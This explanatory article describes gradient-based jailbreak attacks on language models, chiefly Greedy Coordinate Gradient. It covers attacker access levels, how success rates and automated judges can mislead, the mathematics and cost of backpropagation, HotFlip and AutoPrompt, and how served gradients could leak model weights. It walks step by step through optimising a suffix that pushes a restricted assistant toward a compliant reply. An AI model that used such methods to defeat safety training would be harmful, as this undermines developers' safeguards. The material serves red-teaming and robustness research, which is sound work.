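# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on language models: why they need backpropagation, and what is lost without it

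## The attack as a search problem, and the levels of access

An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for input text that makes the model produce an output its developers meant to prevent. An attack that gets the model to answer a request it was safety-trained to refuse is usually called a *jailbreak*. People found early jailbreaks by trying role-play stories and odd phrasings by hand, and attempts to automate this work were mostly disappointing. Then Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a short string to a request and uses the model's internals to guide small substitutions that improve the string.

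GCG depends on backpropagation, the calculation developers use to train neural networks. Backpropagation needs the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and all the intermediate values from running the model. Anyone can get these for a model with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, but for most commercial chatbots only the company has them. Testers also need to know how much an attacker loses without them, since a model can look robust just because the tester's search method was poor.

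### From prompt to output

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant and instructs it to decline anything unrelated to food. A tester wants it to write a poem about the sea.

The tester types the request, and the company's software places it inside a longer text. That text opens with the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions, and includes markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The tester controls only the request. A program called a tokenizer then splits the whole text into tokens, which are units of text from the model's fixed vocabulary of V entries, and represents each token as a number from 1 to V.

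Inside the model, each number becomes a one-hot vector of length V, with a one at the chosen token's position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by a large table selects one row, the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Writing this lookup as a multiplication is useful later because a multiplication can be differentiated.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer lets every position take in information from the positions before it and then transforms the numbers at that position. At the end of the stack the model turns the numbers at the last position into V logits, raw scores for every possible next token. A formula called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_V$ into probabilities:

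$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

One such run from input to output is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values the same prompt can produce different replies.

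The model computes next-token probabilities from the input embeddings using continuous arithmetic. The discrete steps are at the two ends, where someone chooses the input tokens and the software chooses the output tokens.

### The size of the search

The attacker deals with the output end by fixing a target text in advance, typically the opening words of a compliant reply. For the cooking assistant it might be "Sure, here is a poem about the sea". The problem is then to choose n tokens, written x, that make this target as likely as possible. Attackers usually state it as minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

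$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}, x)$$

The probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the loss, its negative logarithm, is a sum with one term per target token. For example, if the model gives the tokens of a three-token target probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.045 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is about 3.1. If a change to x raises the second probability to 0.4, the product rises to 0.18 and the loss falls to about 1.7. The attacker can get all of these probabilities in a single forward pass, without generating any text, by feeding in the prompt, x and the target together.

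GCG puts x at the end of the user's request, but the formulation doesn't require this. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework for such attacks, allows fixed text on both sides of x. When the attacker wants one string that works for many prompts, it sums the loss over all of them. It also allows limits on x, such as a maximum length or a restricted vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of V = 32,000 and n = 20 free tokens, there are 32,000<sup>20</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is too many to enumerate. But there are only 20 × 31,999, or roughly 640,000, ways to swap a single token in any given string, and at most twenty such swaps separate any two strings. So it makes sense to start with one string and move by swaps, though the loss is not guaranteed to fall at every step towards a good string.

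Testing every single-token swap would take 640,000 forward passes per step, which Zou and colleagues dismissed as infeasible. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) gives GCG's usual setting for a 20-token string as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 forward passes for the entire attack. That is 40% of what one exhaustive round of swaps would take. GCG tests fewer than one swap in a thousand at each step, so it has to choose them well. A backward pass, which runs backpropagation from the loss to the input, yields the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. GCG uses the gradient to roughly estimate the effect of all 640,000 swaps at once.

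Images were easier to attack than text because pixel values are continuous. An attacker can nudge every pixel by an amount too small to see, and gradient methods apply directly, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes. A token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token.

### What the attacker gets back

An attacker may be unable to run a backward pass, or even compute the loss, depending on what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defences against several kinds of attack, distinguish three settings on this basis.

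| Access | What the attacker receives | What the attacker can do with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and all intermediate values | Compute it and differentiate it |
| Score | Logits or probabilities, often with the text | Compute it, but not differentiate it |
| Text-only | Generated text or a bare decision | Neither; the attacker has only the output to go on |

Each level includes everything below it. An attacker with the weights can read off scores, and an attacker with scores can see which text scores highest. Real services don't always fit these levels. Nasr and colleagues define score access as scores for every possible token, but a service might return scores for only the few likeliest tokens, which may not include those in the attacker's target. Access is also separate from money. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources at all three levels, reasoning that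 a defence isn't really secure if a few days of computing can defeat it.

Many authors add a middle category called grey-box, but the label tells readers little without a definition because its meaning varies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for access to log-probabilities, which is score access. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for partial knowledge of the architecture or of intermediate features. NIST classifies attackers by what they know about the system, and its grey-box examples include an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Someone running GCG on a downloaded model usually fits that description, though almost everyone else would call them a white-box attacker.

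Papers also disagree about how to label individual attacks. AutoDAN searches for prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates, combines them and mutates the results. Park and colleagues call it white-box, as do Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls it grey-box. Ben-Tov and Sharif class genetic algorithms as methods that query the loss but don't need its gradient. Their classification seems more useful, because a reader who took "white-box" to mean gradient-based would wrongly attribute AutoDAN's results to backpropagation.

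### Counting successes

A low loss is only a means. The tester wanted a poem, and a model can begin "Sure, here is a poem about the sea" and then trail off into nonsense. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack produces the output sought, according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. For n requests, with up to K responses to each,

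$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge passes at least one of the responses to request } i\right]$$

where the bracket counts one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. The name misleads slightly. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the figure is a fraction of goals reached, and an attack may take many tries at each goal.

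The choice of judge alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each, and judged the responses using three procedures. Keyword matching counts any response that contains none of a list of refusal phrases as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. In the third procedure, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, checks for refusal and grades how specific and convincing the answer is.

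| Judge | GCG on Llama 2 | GCG on Vicuna | GCG on Qwen3 | Mean of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 34% | 90% | 74% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-30B with grading rules | 18% | 34% | 28% | 26.8% |

GCG's 90% success rate on Vicuna falls to 34% when Qwen3-30B grades the responses. By the same grades, Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent them without an attack, so GCG gained only five requests out of fifty. On Llama 2, which complied with none of the plain requests, GCG gained nine. These are single runs at 250 steps, half the usual budget, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

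Keyword matching can fail because a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still not answer the request. One of the eight attacks, which translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, scored 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% by the Qwen3-30B grades. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

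Model judges also make errors, and checking them takes human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges with human labels on two collections of responses. The harder collection has 330 responses, none of them an outright refusal, and human annotators had marked 73 as successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed with the annotators on 85.5% of these responses, but only 64.7% of those it marked as successful were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it marked 85 responses as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. The resulting success rate would be 26%, close to the true 22%, even though about a third of the counted successes are false. The best judge in the comparison, JADES, breaks each request into sub-questions and grades the answer to each. It wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed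 attacks in this collection as successful. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same model to make the comparison fair, so the original versions may behave differently.

Errors like these would matter less if they fell evenly on every attack and every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they don't. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the rate one should expect to observe is

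$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge passes and FPR is the share of failures that it passes by mistake. In their example two models both give way half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Its mistakes lean in different directions, though, so one model shows a rate of 46% and the other 60%. They suspect that attacks which append unreadable strings, as GCG does, gain from this. Such strings may be more likely to set off confused responses that judges mistake for compliance. They offer this as a possibility, without a measurement, but it is a reason to be wary of a small lead for GCG over an attack written in plain English.

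An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG scored 31% and a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings by which the software picks tokens. GCG was scored on one response per request, while Generation Exploitation was scored on the best of 392. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed about 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 7B each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. They separately criticise that set of requests because many were fairly innocuous, but any attack that gets many tries still ought to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

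The text around the request can change the result even when the attack, the judge and the number of tries stay the same. Park and colleagues prepared attack prompts against Llama 2 7B under its default configuration, then changed only the system prompt, to one that gave the model a personality and was unrelated to safety. The success rate of one attack that searches by log-probabilities rose from 2% to 58%. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

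## How backpropagation finds the input changes that matter

GCG runs a backward pass to decide which token swaps to test. Developers run the same calculation in training to find how the loss depends on the weights for a fixed text, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and finds how the loss depends on the text. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that one backward pass can compute both gradients.

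### The chain rule, run backwards

A model is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Write the input embeddings as $h_0$ and the output of layer k as $h_k$, so that the loss L depends on the last list, $h_K$. A small change to a layer's input changes its output roughly in proportion. The layer's Jacobian, $J_k$, is the table of these rates, with one entry for each pair of an output number and an input number. By the chain rule, rates multiply along a chain:

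$$\nabla_{h_0} L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top} \, \nabla_{h_K} L$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, and the raised T means that the rows and columns of the table change places.

Multiplying from either end gives the same product, but one direction takes much less work. Suppose each layer takes in and puts out 4,096 numbers. Starting from the right, at the model's output, each step multiplies a table by a single list, which takes about 17 million multiplications. Starting from the left, each step multiplies two tables together, which takes about 69 billion. The faster order therefore runs backwards through the model. It has to carry only one list because the loss is a single number. Software doesn't need to write out the Jacobian, only to compute its product with that list, which *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) calls a vector-Jacobian product.

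In a language model the first step back goes from the loss to the logits. For a single target token t, differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = t]$$

If the model gives the target token a probability of 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.9, so raising the logit by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.009. An attacker with score access to the whole vocabulary can calculate the logit gradients from the probabilities alone. But the next step of backpropagation requires the weights that turn the last layer's output into logits, so an attacker without those weights can't continue.

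Each step after that uses its layer's weights, its activations (the intermediate values from the forward pass), or both. Where a layer multiplies its input by a weight, the rate of change is the weight. Where a layer multiplies two numbers u and v that both depend on the input, as attention layers in a language model do, the rate for u is the current value of v, and vice versa. So the software has to keep those values from the forward pass or, as *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) notes, recompute them when it needs them.

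Real models also branch. One number can feed into many later ones, and its effects then add up. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give the general rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\bar{v}_j = \sum_{i} \bar{v}_i \, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial v_j}$$

where $\bar{v}_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the intermediate value $v_j$, and the sum runs over every value that the model computes directly from $v_j$. In a language model, later positions take in information from earlier ones, so the gradient at one token's embedding collects contributions from all the positions after it.

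### A two-layer example

Take a model with two input numbers, x = (1, 2), and treat its single output as the loss. The first layer multiplies x by the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer adds up the two results with weights $w_2 = (3, -1)$.

On the forward pass, the first row of $W_1$ gives 1 − 2 = −1 and the second gives 2 + 2 = 4. ReLU turns (−1, 4) into (0, 4), and the output is 3 × 0 − 1 × 4 = −4. The backward pass starts with 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself, and works back through the network one operation at a time.

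| Step back through | Calculation | Result | Internal quantity it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 1 × (3, −1) | (3, −1) | The weights $w_2$ |
| ReLU | (3 × 0, −1 × 1) | (0, −1) | The stored values (−1, 4), for their signs |
| First layer | 0 × (1, −1) − 1 × (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | The weights $W_1$ |

The gradient is (−2, −1), so a small increase in either input lowers the output, and increasing the first input lowers it twice as fast. Someone who sees only the output, −4, doesn't have any of the values in the last column.

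The gradient depends on the activations as well as the weights. At x = (3, 2), the same model has stored values of (1, 8), and ReLU leaves both unchanged because they are positive. The output is −5 and the gradient is (1, −4), so raising the first input now raises the output.

The example also shows that a gradient can be accurate for a small change but wrong for a larger one. Moving from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2) changes the output from −4 to −4.2, as the gradient predicts. Continuing at the same rate to (3, 2) would give −8, but the true output is −5, because the first intermediate number becomes positive along the way and begins to contribute.

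ReLU has no single slope at zero, so the software has to pick one. Gasnikov and colleagues show that this choice can produce a wrong derivative, using the function |t| − |t|, which is always zero. A program that picked a slope of 1 for the first |t| and −1 for the second would report a derivative of 2 at t = 0 instead of 0. The backward pass gives the true gradient away from such points, apart from rounding error.

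### What a gradient costs

Someone who could only run the toy model, without opening it, could still find its gradient by nudging each input in turn. The outputs at (1, 2), (1.1, 2) and (1, 2.1) are −4, −4.2 and −4.1. Dividing each change by the step of 0.1 gives (−2, −1) again. This method is called one-sided finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + s\,e_i) - f(x)}{s}$$

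where s is the step and $e_i$ has a one at position i and zeros elsewhere. With d inputs it takes d + 1 evaluations, one at the current point and one for each nudge.

A string of 20 tokens with 4,096-dimensional embeddings has 81,920 input numbers, so computing one gradient by finite differences would take 81,921 forward passes, one for each number and one for the unchanged input. GCG needs a new gradient at each of its 500 steps, so finite differences would increase the number of forward passes in an attack from 256,000 to about 41 million.

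A backward pass takes only a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass, whatever the number of inputs. Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle, and it was slow to gain recognition. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called it "a common misconception" that computing a function of n variables together with its gradient takes n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5. Griewank rediscovered backpropagation in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. Seppo Linnainmaa had developed the method in 1970 to track rounding errors.

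A product of many numbers, an example Gasnikov and colleagues also use, shows why the principle holds. Multiplying 1,000 numbers together one at a time takes 999 multiplications. The derivative with respect to any one of them is the product of the other 999, so calculating all 1,000 derivatives separately takes almost a million multiplications. The backward pass revisits each of the 999 multiplications once and multiplies the rate it has carried back by each of the two stored factors. This adds at most 1,998 multiplications, which brings the total to at most three times the original number. The same reasoning covers any program made of simple operations, because each operation has only a few inputs and the backward pass does a fixed amount of work for each input.

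The exact multiple depends on which operations one counts. Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that computing a function and all its partial derivatives together takes at most three times as many operations as computing the function alone. But they counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant, and Gasnikov and colleagues warn against comparing their three with bounds on all arithmetic. An attacker treats the model's weights as constants, so Baur and Strassen's count would leave out most of a language model's computation. Baydin and colleagues cite a more useful bound from a textbook by Griewank and Andrea Walther, which puts the multiple for all operations below 6 and typically at 2 to 3. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at 4 to 5. An attacker can often use a little less computation than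 someone training the model, because an attacker can skip the gradients of the weights.

Measured times agree with the theory. Baydin and colleagues timed gradient calculations for a formula from thermodynamics with different numbers of inputs. With 8 inputs, finding the gradient by finite differences took about 7 times as long as evaluating the formula, and with 50 inputs about 29 times. Backpropagation took about twice as long as evaluating the formula in both cases.

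The gradient therefore accounts for little of GCG's compute. Even if each backward pass took as much compute as five forward passes, 500 of them would add only about 1% to the 256,000 forward passes that test candidate swaps. But in attacks that take a single gradient step and test no candidates, the backward pass can account for most of the compute, according to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026). The paper tries to avoid the backward pass by predicting the gradient from the model's intermediate values.

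Backpropagation uses a lot of memory. In the simplest version, the software stores values for every operation of the forward pass, so memory use grows with the length of the calculation. Griewank describes a compromise called checkpointing, in which the software keeps only some of the values and recomputes the rest.

The principle also applies only to functions with a single output. As Griewank puts it, there is no cheap Jacobian principle, since the computation generally grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Finding how each of 32,000 logits at one position responds to the input would take about 32,000 backward passes. An attacker avoids this by fixing a target text in advance, which gives a single loss to differentiate.

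Finite differences can also be inaccurate. Moving the toy model's input from (1, 2) to (3, 2) gives an estimated slope of −0.5 instead of −2, because the slope changes between the two points. If the step is very small, the two outputs are nearly equal and rounding error obscures the difference between them. Baydin and colleagues still consider the number of evaluations the main obstacle to using finite differences in machine learning, since neural networks tolerate imprecise gradients fairly well.

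An attacker who can only send text to a chatbot can't estimate the gradient by nudging one embedding number at a time. Each token selects a fixed row of the embedding table, so no text can change just one of an embedding's 4,096 numbers by 0.1. Even with the model's full output scores, the attacker can only swap whole tokens and see how the loss changes. Estimators that nudge all the inputs at once in random directions need far fewer evaluations, but those that nudge embeddings can't be used through text either.

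### Scoring every token at once

The gradient at an embedding tells the attacker which way to move 4,096 numbers, but the attacker can only choose among V tokens. The one-hot vector connects the two, because multiplying it by the embedding matrix E, which has V rows, one per token, gives the token's embedding. If g is the gradient at the embedding in one position, one more application of the chain rule gives the gradient at the one-hot vector:

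$$\nabla_{e} L = E\,g$$

This is a list of V scores. The score of token b is $E_b \cdot g$, the result of multiplying b's embedding by g number by number and adding up. If the position currently holds token a, the estimated effect of replacing it with b is

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot g$$

that is, b's score minus a's. The most promising replacements at a position are therefore the tokens with the lowest scores. Zou and colleagues call this a linearised approximation, since it assumes that the rate at the current token holds all the way to the new one.

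One backward pass gives the gradient g at every position in the prompt. Multiplying each g by the embedding matrix E gives a score for every vocabulary token at every position. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 scores. Computing them takes about 2.6 billion extra multiplications, fewer than a model with 7 billion weights performs to process one token in a forward pass.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the same table for a harmless purpose. It searches for text that strongly activates a chosen direction among the intermediate values of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, to learn what that direction represents. Only the quantity being differentiated changes, and the calculation works for any single number that a user can compute from the model's internals.

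The toy model shows how the estimates can mislead. Suppose its input x is now a token's embedding, and the vocabulary has four possible replacements for that token. The predictions use the gradient (−2, −1) at the current token.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (1, 2) | −4 | −4 |
| A | (0, 3) | −3 | −3 |
| B | (1.5, 2) | −5 | −5 |
| C | (3, 2) | −8 | −5 |
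| D | (5, 0) | −10 | 5 |

An attacker who wants the lowest output would pick D based on the gradient's estimate, but D is the worst choice. The predictions are exact for A and B, where the first number stays negative and ReLU keeps it at zero, but they fail for C and D, where that number becomes positive. Real embeddings are also separate points, often far apart, and a language model has many more nonlinearities than this example. So GCG uses the scores only to make a shortlist, then samples candidates from it and runs a forward pass on each one.

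### When the owner returns the gradient

Computing an exact gradient with a practical amount of compute requires a backward pass through the model's internals, but the attacker doesn't have to run it. If a company accepted a prompt and a target text, ran the backward pass itself and returned the table of token scores, an attacker could run GCG without having the weights. Score access would be enough to test the shortlist of candidate tokens.

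Companies have had a reason to offer input gradients, which can help explain a model's decisions. A common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output, and the most basic saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that offering such explanations could let users reconstruct the model itself.

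The simplest case is a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Its gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient query reveals them all. For two-layer ReLU networks, Milli and colleagues use the fact that the gradient stays constant until the input to a hidden unit changes sign. Their method searches along a line through the input space for two nearby points with different gradients. Subtracting one gradient from the other then isolates the contribution of the hidden unit that switched.

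The toy model works the same way. Its gradient is (−2, −1) at (1, 2) and (1, −4) at (3, 2). The difference is (3, −3), which is the first row of $W_1$, (1, −1), multiplied by its second-layer weight of 3. This subtraction reveals the row up to scale but does not determine its sign, because a unit switching on changes the gradient in the same way as its mirror image switching off. Milli and colleagues determine the signs with further queries for the model's outputs.

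They prove that for a network with h hidden units this takes on the order of h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. The proof assumes that the rows of first-layer weights are linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. Using outputs alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of inputs. The extra factor of roughly d again comes from finite differences, since their method also works without gradients if the attacker estimates each gradient by nudging the d inputs in turn.

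Milli and colleagues also tried a rougher method on image classifiers. They trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original, and compared it with a copy trained on outputs alone.

| Model they copied | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
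| Small convolutional network | Small colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, leaked practically as much as the raw gradient, so smoothing didn't protect the model's owner. Gradients gave the attacker less of an advantage on larger models. On VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image networks, they cut the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the attacker tried to copy VGG11 using a ResNet-18.

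These are small models by today's standards, and the service that returns explanations was hypothetical. A language model would be much harder to copy in full. Milli and colleagues argue that a query can't reveal more numbers than its gradient contains, and by that count, copying a model with 7 billion weights would take at least 85,000 gradients of 20-token strings. Longer prompts would lower the figure, since each gradient would contain more numbers.

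Part of a language model could leak much sooner. Each position's list of token scores is the embedding matrix multiplied by some list of 4,096 numbers. In principle, 4,096 sufficiently varied score lists, or about 205 queries with 20 tokens each, would determine the embedding matrix up to a change of coordinates. Serving gradients would therefore guide attackers' searches directly and also help them build a copy of the model on which they could run their own backward passes. Milli and colleagues leave open whether an explanation can be useful without leaking the model, and note that there is no agreed measure of an explanation's quality.

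## Searching over tokens with the gradient

Before GCG, researchers used the estimate $(E_b - E_a) \cdot g$ first to fool text classifiers and later to write prompts for harmless tasks. GCG differs from these earlier methods mainly in how it checks the estimate and how much of the string it searches at each step.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that processes news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. They wanted any wrong topic, so they looked for the character swap that would most increase the loss on the right one. They wrote a swap from character a to character b as a change to the one-hot vector, with −1 at a's place, +1 at b's and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this by the gradient of the classifier's loss J gives

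$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

which is b's score minus a's, as in GCG. In one case, changing a single letter of the word "mood" moved a story about Soweto's centenary from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%.

To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. It computes a new gradient after every swap but chooses swaps only by their estimated effects. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and under those rules they could change the classification of only 2% of the film reviews they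 tried.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to study what BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks in text, had learned in training, rather than to fool them. For film reviews, it placed a few adjustable "trigger" tokens and a blank after the review, and searched for triggers that made the model fill the blank with a word matching the review's sentiment. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one trigger position, uses the gradient to list the k most promising tokens there, runs a forward pass on each, and keeps the token with the best measured result. In the sentiment experiments, k was 10 or 100.

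The triggers the search found were mostly strings of unrelated words, but they worked better than a prompt Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews was 91.4% with the automatic prompt and 85.2% with the manual one. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%.

GCG keeps AutoPrompt's two stages, shortlisting tokens by gradient and choosing among them by forward pass, but takes candidates from every position at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the differences between the two algorithms subtle modifications. The gradient estimate has not changed since HotFlip, and *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants misleading documents for a retrieval system to find, still uses HotFlip's formula to rank replacement tokens.

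### One iteration of GCG

In the cooking assistant example, a request for a poem about the sea is followed by 20 free tokens, which can all start as exclamation marks. With the settings of Zou and colleagues and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one iteration goes as follows.

1. Run a forward pass on the prompt, the string and the target text, then a backward pass to get the gradient at each of the 20 positions.
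2. At each position, score all 32,000 tokens and list the 256 with the lowest scores.
3. Draw 512 swaps. For each one, pick a position at random, then a token at random from that position's list.
4. Run a forward pass on each of the 512 resulting strings to get its exact loss.
5. Replace the current string with the one that has the lowest loss, and start again.

The lists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the single-token swaps available. The 512 draws cover roughly a tenth of these, about 26 at each position. GCG uses the gradient only to choose which tokens go on each list. The draw ignores their order within the list, so GCG has only about a 10% chance of testing the top-ranked token at any given position.

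GCG can therefore work with a poor gradient. Ciosek and colleagues, who replace the true gradient with a predicted one, point out that the prediction only has to rank enough useful swaps high enough to make the lists, because GCG then uses the true loss to choose among them.

GCG as Zou and colleagues wrote it always moves to the best of the 512 candidates, which don't include the current string, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG to look for the input that produced a known output, accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss. Both versions consider only strings one swap away from the current one, and the result depends on the starting string. When Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to activate chosen directions inside Gemma 2 2B, the starting string strongly affected whether they found a good prompt, and strings they optimised in parallel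 often finished with very different losses.

GCG works on token IDs, but anyone using the finished string sends it as text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, it may encode the text of two neighbouring tokens as a single token. GCG therefore converts each candidate to text, tokenizes it again, and discards it if the tokens have changed, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. If every candidate fails this check, GCG keeps them all.

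### Why GCG checks the shortlist

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, x and y, and the loss at one position is

$$L(x, y) = (x - 1)^2 + 2(y - 0.5)^2$$

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1.5 and the gradient is (2(x − 1), 4(y − 0.5)) = (−2, −2). The vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | True change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
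| A | (3, 1) | −8 | +3 | 4.5 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

For token A, the prediction is (3, 1) · (−2, −2) = −6 − 2 = −8. An attacker who relied only on the predictions would pick A and triple the loss. If the attacker instead ran a forward pass on each of the two tokens with the best predictions, A and B, they would choose B, the best token available.

This loss has no sharp corners, so the trouble comes only from the length of the step. For a step of $(d_x, d_y)$ from the current token, the true change is

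$$-2d_x - 2d_y + d_x^2 + 2d_y^2$$

The gradient gives the first two terms but not the last two. Doubling the step doubles the predicted change but quadruples the omitted part. For A, the omitted part is 9 + 2 = 11, so the predicted fall of 8 is actually a rise of 3. For B, the omitted part is only 1.5.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that purely gradient-based attacks on text did badly because the steps between word embeddings are long and because activations like ReLU have kinks. Even synonyms can have embeddings some way apart. Their attack uses the size of the gradient to decide which words to change, then searches for replacements by measuring the classifier's output.

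The ranking also favors long steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that the product $(E_b - E_a) \cdot g$ depends on both a step's length and how well it lines up with the downhill direction, so a distant token can outrank a better-aligned one nearby. In the example, the downhill direction is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between it and the step, which is 1 for perfect alignment, is 0.89 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.71 for C. Ranking by direction alone would have put B first. That works here because B is also close to the minimum, but a well-aligned token can still overshoot the minimum.

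Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured how well the gradient ranks token swaps in retrieval models, which match questions to passages. The gradient's first choice was the best swap 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess from a vocabulary of 30,000 would be among the ten best about 0.03% of the time. The gradient was therefore much better than chance in these models, but an attack that always took its first choice would usually have missed the best swap. The results may differ for a language model's loss on a whole target text.

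### Counting the cost

A standard GCG run takes 500 backward passes, each with a forward pass before it, in addition to its 256,000 candidate evaluations. *GPT, But Backwards* gives a total of about 490,700 forward passes for 700 steps with 700 candidates each, made up of 490,000 candidate evaluations and 700 passes for the gradients.

Searching for one string that works on many requests takes more computation, because each candidate needs a forward pass for every request. With all 25 of the requests that Zou and colleagues used, a single step would take 12,800 evaluations. They start with one request and add the next only when the string works on those already included, so the early steps need fewer evaluations. At each step they limit the length of each request's gradient, so that no single request dominates the candidate lists, and then add the gradients together.

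A full run takes tens of minutes for one request, according to *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), which stopped after 20 steps for efficiency. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also limited the search to keep the computation feasible.

| Work | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidate evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
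| Zou and colleagues | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| *GPT, But Backwards* | 700 | 700 | 490,000 |
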